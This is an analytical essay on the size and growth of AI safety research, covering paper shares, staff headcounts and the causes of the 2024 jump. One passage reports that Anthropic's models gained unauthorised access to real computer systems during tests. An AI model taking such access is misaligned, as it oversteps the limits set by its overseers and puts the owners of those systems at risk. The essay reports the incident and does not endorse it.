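The companies that build the strongest models would be the most interesting places to measure the safety share, but they are also among the hardest places to measure it. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared papers on generative AI from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with papers from six American universities, from January 2020 to March 2025. They used a language model to identify research on safety and reliability, including policy research and studies of products already in use. They split credit for joint papers in proportion to each institution's authors, so a company with two of a paper's four authors got credit for half the paper.

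On this measure, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The raw counts give nearly the same shares, 15% and 12%. Strauss and colleagues found 383 safety papers from companies and 795 from universities. Their table lists 2,157 and 6,104 papers for all generative AI, but these add up to the study's stated total of 9,439 only if the safety papers are added, so the raw shares are calculated with them included in the totals.

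These are much higher than the conference figures, partly because the definition is broader and the comparison is only with generative AI. They are also five-year averages, so they cannot show whether the share was rising.

ETO's totals for 2019 to 2024 cover a wider set of companies. Safety articles, broadly defined, make up 9.0% of AI articles at IBM, 7.9% at Amazon, 7.1% at Meta, 7.0% at Microsoft, 4.8% at Tencent and 3.4% at Alibaba (calculated from those totals). All of these are above the 3% for AI research in general. The definition includes work on reliability and bias, which a company like IBM that sells software to banks and hospitals has good reason to study whether or not it worries about losing control of AI.

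Published papers probably overstate how much of a company's research effort goes into safety. A company has commercial reasons to keep a better training method secret. It has fewer reasons to hide a better test for deception, and publishing the test may improve its reputation. Strauss and colleagues saw signs of a general fall in publication between 2023 and 2024, steepest at Google DeepMind, possibly for competitive reasons. If a company published 100 capabilities papers and ten safety papers one year, then 50 and ten the next, safety's share of its papers would rise from 9% to 17% even if no researcher had moved into safety.

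Staff numbers, as far as outsiders know them, suggest that safety can account for a substantial share of a company's publications but a very small share of its staff. The 2025 headcount lists 40 technical safety FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. OpenAI had about 3,000 employees by then, so 15 would be 0.5% of them. The figure of 15 is almost certainly too low, since the Superalignment team alone had about 20 people before OpenAI dissolved it, but even three times as many would be only 1.5% of the staff. Many of the 3,000 were not researchers, so the share of researchers working on safety would be higher.

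### Has safety kept in step with the rest of the field?

The answer depends on which of these measures one uses:

| Measure | 2022 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers accepted at the three main conferences | 4,998 | 12,249 | 2.45 times |
| Safety papers among them | 48 | 744 | 15.5 times |
| Safety share of papers | 1.0% | 6.1% | 6.3 times |
| Technical safety FTEs | about 300 | about 600 | 2 times |
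| Safety papers for each FTE | 0.16 | 1.24 | 7.8 times |

The number of safety papers grew far faster than the field's total, but the number of people in safety organisations may have grown slightly more slowly than the field. If the number of machine learning researchers rose as fast as the number of accepted papers, the share of them in full-time safety jobs fell by nearly a fifth. A reader of the headcount reached a similar view, guessing from the growth of AI companies and of paper output that the capabilities workforce was expanding by 30% to 40% a year, or 2.2 to 2.7 times in three years. If the safety workforce grew 2.7 times, though, its share held steady or rose a little. The headcounts are too rough to show whether the share fell, held steady or rose.

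The increase in the last row of the table must come mostly from papers by people the headcount never included, since full-time safety researchers can't plausibly have become eight times as productive in three years. Some full-time researchers did start sending conferences the kind of work they used to post on forums, and some of the added papers must be work that authors would previously have described differently.

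Safety's share of papers can grow without any growth in full-time staff. In a hypothetical field, 1,000 researchers each write four papers a year on their own. If 100 of them make one of their four papers a safety paper, 2.5% of papers are about safety and 10% of researchers have worked on it, but nobody does so full-time. A headcount of staff at safety organisations would be zero. The full-time equivalent would be 25 researchers, but measuring that would require asking each researcher how they spend their time.

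The sixfold rise in the share of papers therefore fits best with many researchers each adding a single safety project, the smallest of the moves described at the beginning. It would also fit with many new doctoral students who study only safety, since the headcount misses most of them too. The totals alone aren't enough to distinguish between these cases.

Someone who thinks each advance in capabilities creates new safety problems might take "in step" to require more than equal growth rates, and look at the ratio between the two kinds of work. That ratio has improved greatly. The main conferences had 103 other papers for every safety paper in 2022, 15 in 2025 and 11 in 2026. The absolute gap still widened between 2022 and 2025, because the annual number of safety papers rose by 696 and the number of other papers by 6,555.

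If researchers have to solve a particular set of problems before AI systems become too powerful to control, the years of skilled work spent on those problems before then matter much more than either ratio. The increase from about 300 to 600 full-time researchers is then the more relevant figure, since most conference papers on safety may be about other problems. Growth in capabilities research matters mainly because it may leave less time for the work.

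## Did established researchers switch, and did lower barriers cause it?

People outside the known safety organisations must have written most of the safety papers added since 2022. They could be established researchers who switched to safety, newcomers to research, people who did one safety project alongside their other work, or people who relabelled their existing work as safety. Only the switchers clearly made the sacrifices that established researchers complain about.

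### How to tell them apart

Most of the difference would show in an author's publication record:

| Source of the added paper | What the author's record would show |
|---|---|
| A switch | Years of capabilities papers, then mostly safety papers |
| A newcomer | Little or nothing before the first safety paper |
| One added project | One or two safety papers among many on other subjects |
| Relabelling | Earlier papers with nearly the same methods and questions, under another name |

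A good study would track what everyone who wrote a safety paper in 2024 published before and after it, and compare them with similar authors who stayed in capabilities. No such study of safety researchers seems to exist.

The design has worked in a neighbouring field. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) separates established researchers in natural language processing (NLP) who moved to other conferences from those who stayed, and looks separately at where new researchers published their first three papers. Its findings on topic change depended on how finely subjects were classified. Under a broad classification, both movers and stayers had a median similarity of about 0.95 to their own earlier work, so hardly anyone seemed to have changed topic. But that classification put about 74% of the papers under "Artificial Intelligence". With narrower topics, the movers had clearly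 drifted further than the stayers. A safety study with broad categories would probably find no switchers, even if there were many.

### Who wrote the added papers?

The best direct evidence comes from searching the safety papers in the three-conference count for links to known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text was available did, or 16%. Linked papers therefore increased by 145 and unlinked papers by 800, so about 85% of the growth came from papers with no link to these groups.

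The search probably missed about a tenth of the affiliations, but even if it had missed half the links in 2026, more than two thirds of the growth would still have come from outside.

Safety research has spread, and most people who publish it at these conferences now do so without a visible job, fellowship or grant from the safety community. The absence of such a link doesn't show why they chose the work. A professor who is very worried about AI takeover but pays students from an ordinary university grant would have no link, and neither would a student who chose to study jailbreaks because the experiments were quick. The figures also leave out career stage, so they can't be used to distinguish a famous professor from a first-year doctoral student.

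Many of these authors may have written about safety only once. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences, by 20,690 authors. Only 4,564 authors (22%) had more than one paper in the collection, as did 1,233 (13%) of the 9,634 who had written only on safety.

This roughly fits a field where researchers are adding single projects, but it would also fit a field full of beginners. Many authors wrote their first safety paper too recently to have published a second, and the collection stops before the 2025 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML. Some were students who then left research. Others may have contributed a small part of a paper with many authors. To separate these cases, one would need to know how many papers each person had written on other subjects. Someone with 30 papers on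 image recognition and one on safety, for example, is an established researcher who has added a project.

A high share of newcomers in AI safety would not show that barriers had kept established researchers out, because newcomers are common throughout computer science. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) reports that the number of people posting computer science preprints on arXiv, a site for sharing papers, nearly doubled between 2021 and 2025, although more than half of the 2021 authors posted nothing in 2025. About two thirds of the authors active in 2025 were new entrants. If safety recruited in the same proportions, most of its authors would be newcomers even if established researchers could move easily.

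Newcomers whose first paper had an established co-author were 19.2 percentage points more likely to publish again within three years than those in teams made up only of newcomers. The ratio of the two rates was 1.37, which implies rates of about 71% and 52%. If the same holds in safety, where experienced supervisors are scarce, many of the new authors may not stay.

Established researchers normally change topic slowly. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) measured how much authors' topics shifted from one period to the next in five subfields. On a scale where 0 means no change, the median shift was mostly between 0.25 and 0.30 in all five, and most authors kept fairly stable topics.

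But many of them moved quickly once language models became popular. Movva, Balachandar and colleagues (2023), in *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research*, examined 16,979 preprints posted between January 2018 and September 2023. Among last authors, usually a paper's senior researchers, the share with no earlier NLP paper rose from 29% in 2022 to 39% in 2023. Among first authors it rose from 41% to 50%, and 57% of these new first authors had already published in another field. So more than a quarter of first authors on language-model papers in 2023 had come from another research field.

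Most of them brought language models into their old field instead of taking up the questions of NLP. Software engineers, for example, had the models write code. A security researcher who starts attacking chatbots makes a similar move and gives up very little expertise. Conference counts would include this person as a new safety author, but they have hardly switched in the sense that Hill and colleagues' pivot penalty measures.

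*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) looked at a bigger change, the move into AI from other fields. Researchers were most likely to move in mid-career. They were less likely to move the longer they had worked in their field and in years when they published a lot, and more likely to move when they had a gap in publishing. If safety recruits in the same way, it mostly gets established researchers when they have little to lose. That would fit the idea that researchers are held back by what they would give up, though those whose work is going well may also stay because they enjoy it.

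### How much is old work under a new name?

Even careful studies can disagree about which papers count as safety research. Silva compared classifications with those of Roytburg and Miller for papers that appeared in both collections. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, Silva's method put only 27% in that class, with 31% under reliability and 32% under general machine learning. So someone could count as a safety researcher in one study but not in the other for the same work.

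The subjects of the papers changed along with the models. In 2020, 56% of the safety papers in Silva's count were about understanding how models work. By 2025 that had fallen to about a third, and 60% were in categories that mostly concern attacking, testing or constraining models, up from 18%. Theoretical work on goal-directed agents fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. Since the total grew from 34 papers to 1,282, that is about six theory papers in 2020 and eight in 2025. Almost all the growth was in work that looks familiar to an ordinary machine learning researcher.

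As the number of safety papers grew, the papers that Silva's first pass picked out more often had safety as a main goal and less often as a side note, which suggests that relabelling isn't the whole explanation. However, the classifier was given only titles and abstracts, and an author who relabels a project will naturally rewrite the abstract to make safety sound like the purpose. A stricter test would be to describe each paper's experiments without words such as "safety" and "alignment", then check whether the same group had published similar experiments before 2022.

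Relabelled work isn't evidence that anyone overcame a barrier to write the paper, but it can still be useful. A defence against jailbreaks protects people whether its inventor calls it alignment or security.

### What could have caused the jump in 2024?

Safety's share of papers at the main conferences nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.2%. Authors submitted the 2024 papers between September 2023 and May 2024, and most of the projects must have begun months earlier, so a cause that appeared in 2025 can't explain the increase.

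| Possible cause | When it appeared | Early enough? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | Yes |
| Language models as the common object of study | Growing before 2022, much faster in 2023 | Yes |
| Companies' need for reliable chatbots | Urgent once chatbots became mass products | Yes |
| Warnings by Bengio and Hinton | Spring 2023 | Yes, though only just for the first deadline |
| NSF's programme on safe learning systems | Call for proposals in February 2023 | For few papers, since researchers first had to win a grant |
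| OpenAI's Fast Grants | December 2023 | At most for the last deadline |
| AAAI's alignment track, the Alignment Project and the recent surge in philanthropy | 2025 and 2026 | No |

Most of the new money and new venues came too late to explain the increase. The timing fits a funding explanation even less well than the table suggests, because the FTX Future Fund collapsed the same month ChatGPT came out. Older funders such as Open Philanthropy no doubt paid for some of the 2024 papers, but they were already giving money when the share was 1%.

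Later funding may have sustained the growth but did not visibly speed it up, since the share rose by 2.7 percentage points in 2024, 1.9 in 2025 and 2.2 in 2026. Much of the money committed in 2025 and 2026 has not had time to produce papers, so it could still have an effect.

One barrier did fall in time, because language models gave alignment the well-defined problems it had lacked. But this is hard to separate from the explanation that everyone had started studying language models, since the two are largely the same event. Suppose that a tenth of language-model papers had always been about safety. If language-model papers then grew from 15% to 42% of a conference, these safety papers would grow from 1.5% to 4.2% without anyone becoming more interested in safety. These numbers are invented, but they show why we need the missing figure, safety's share of language-model papers. If that share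 also rose, something besides the popularity of the models contributed to the growth.

Changed beliefs about risk probably influenced researchers' choice of topics less than one might expect. Researchers who feared losing control of AI would presumably want to work on control, scheming and dangerous capabilities, but very few conference papers cover those subjects. Some of these researchers may have chosen interpretability because they already had the skills for it, or because they thought it would help with everything else. Still, the mix of papers seems to reflect what interested researchers could easily do much more than what worried ones thought most urgent.

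Companies' needs fit the mix of research better. Strauss and colleagues found that companies' safety papers were concentrated in alignment and in testing and evaluation, the two areas where research accelerated most. Both are useful to companies that sell chatbots. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a review of 80 papers from leading companies, notes that such research can sometimes make a system both safer and more capable, so a company may have two reasons to pay for it.

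But company researchers can't have written most of the added papers. Movva and colleagues found that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta together produced 13.0% of language-model papers in 2023, down from 19.3% in earlier years. If commercial demand drove the growth, it must have done so mostly through universities, for example by leading students to choose subjects that would help them get company jobs.

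The effects of these causes are hard to separate because ChatGPT set off several of them. It drew researchers to language models, made chatbot failures a commercial problem, and helped change Bengio's mind. The grants and conference tracks came too late to have caused the jump, but the other causes all happened within a few months of each other, so their timing doesn't show how much each contributed.

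### When the employer decides

Some recent moves into safety were the employer's decision, not the researcher's. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, incidents it describes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company then temporarily reassigned 150 product engineers, mainly to security work, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

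A second round of reassignments involved people closer to capabilities research. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train its models and run them for users. It was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. The company also postponed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay.

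A reassigned employee avoids nearly all the losses in the simple model of the decision. They keep their salary, their unvested shares, and their access to the company's computers and models. The employer pays for the weeks or months of retraining, so the employee loses little from d. K is also close to zero, because colleagues have no reason to think someone eccentric for doing what the company asked, and a temporary transfer comes with a job to return to. The main personal risk is slower promotion if managers later give more credit to people who stayed on the product.

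For the same reason, these transfers are weak evidence on whether the barriers have fallen for everyone else. They show how fast a company can move experienced people when its leaders want to. An academic who made the same change alone would have to find money, persuade students and explain the new subject to a grant committee.

Much of the work also isn't safety research. Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and it is replacing outside software with its own. This makes models harder to steal, which could prevent serious harm, but it isn't research into how to make AI systems safe, such as developing a new way to detect deception. The published accounts don't separate the staff who do security work from those who do safety research. Adding 250 people to the 2025 estimate of 600 full-time technical safety researchers would raise it by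 42%, but if only a fifth of the 250 did safety research, the rise would be 8%.

### Reasons to stay in capabilities

Even experienced people who want to move can find it slow. *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* draws on interviews with 18 professionals who were making substantial efforts to join the field. Many came from hiring and management, so machine learning researchers may not face the same difficulties. *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* draws on 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders, and attributes very selective hiring to a shortage of supervisors, which hurts junior applicants more than established researchers.

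Other researchers stay in capabilities work on principle, for example because they think safety is best served from within capabilities teams. The people who design and train a model make decisions that a separate safety team can only try to repair later. A report for the US Department of Defense estimated that about 75% of the most critical decisions for a system's safety come early in its development. Some of Anthropic's current plans also depend on capabilities staff. Mathur mentions changing the training data to improve alignment, and checking whether a major new algorithm would make models harder to monitor before the company adopts the algorithm.

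This reason is stronger for some jobs than others. A researcher who chooses the training data, or can stop the company adopting an algorithm that hides a model's reasoning, may well do more for safety there than in a new post. Someone who makes the model answer faster has much less influence over its safety. It would help to ask researchers who give this reason which decision in the past year would have gone differently without them. If they can't name one, they are probably using the argument to justify keeping a job they would have kept anyway.

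Good intentions inside a company are also not always enough. OpenAI's Superalignment team struggled to get computing power even though the company's chief scientist helped lead it. Anthropic talks about safety more than most companies, but it still moved people from their usual teams to separate safety projects, evidently because it didn't think leaving them in place was enough.

The other principled objection is that safety work speeds up capabilities. The best example is training on human feedback, the alignment work that made chatbots more useful. Even a small acceleration could take away a lot of research time. If a project brings dangerous systems one working day closer, every other safety researcher has one day less. With 600 full-time researchers and 240 working days in a year, that is a loss of 2.5 years of work. A one-year project with this side effect would be worth doing only if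 it achieved more than 2.5 ordinary years of safety research.

However, few papers bring anything forward by a whole day, and researchers can choose subjects where the danger is smaller, such as removing weapons-related knowledge from a model. Some safety researchers argue that more than a dozen lines of research largely avoid the problem. In other lines of research, researchers can at least use a test like Ren and colleagues' to check whether a safety score mostly tracks general capability.

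More importantly, the objection gives almost nobody a reason to stay in capabilities research, where making systems more capable is the goal rather than a side effect. Someone who takes it seriously should choose a different safety project or leave AI. The exception is a researcher whose current subject is too far from the frontier to speed up anything dangerous, and whose most likely safety project would make chatbots more helpful. That person might do less harm by staying put, but could also pick a better safety project.
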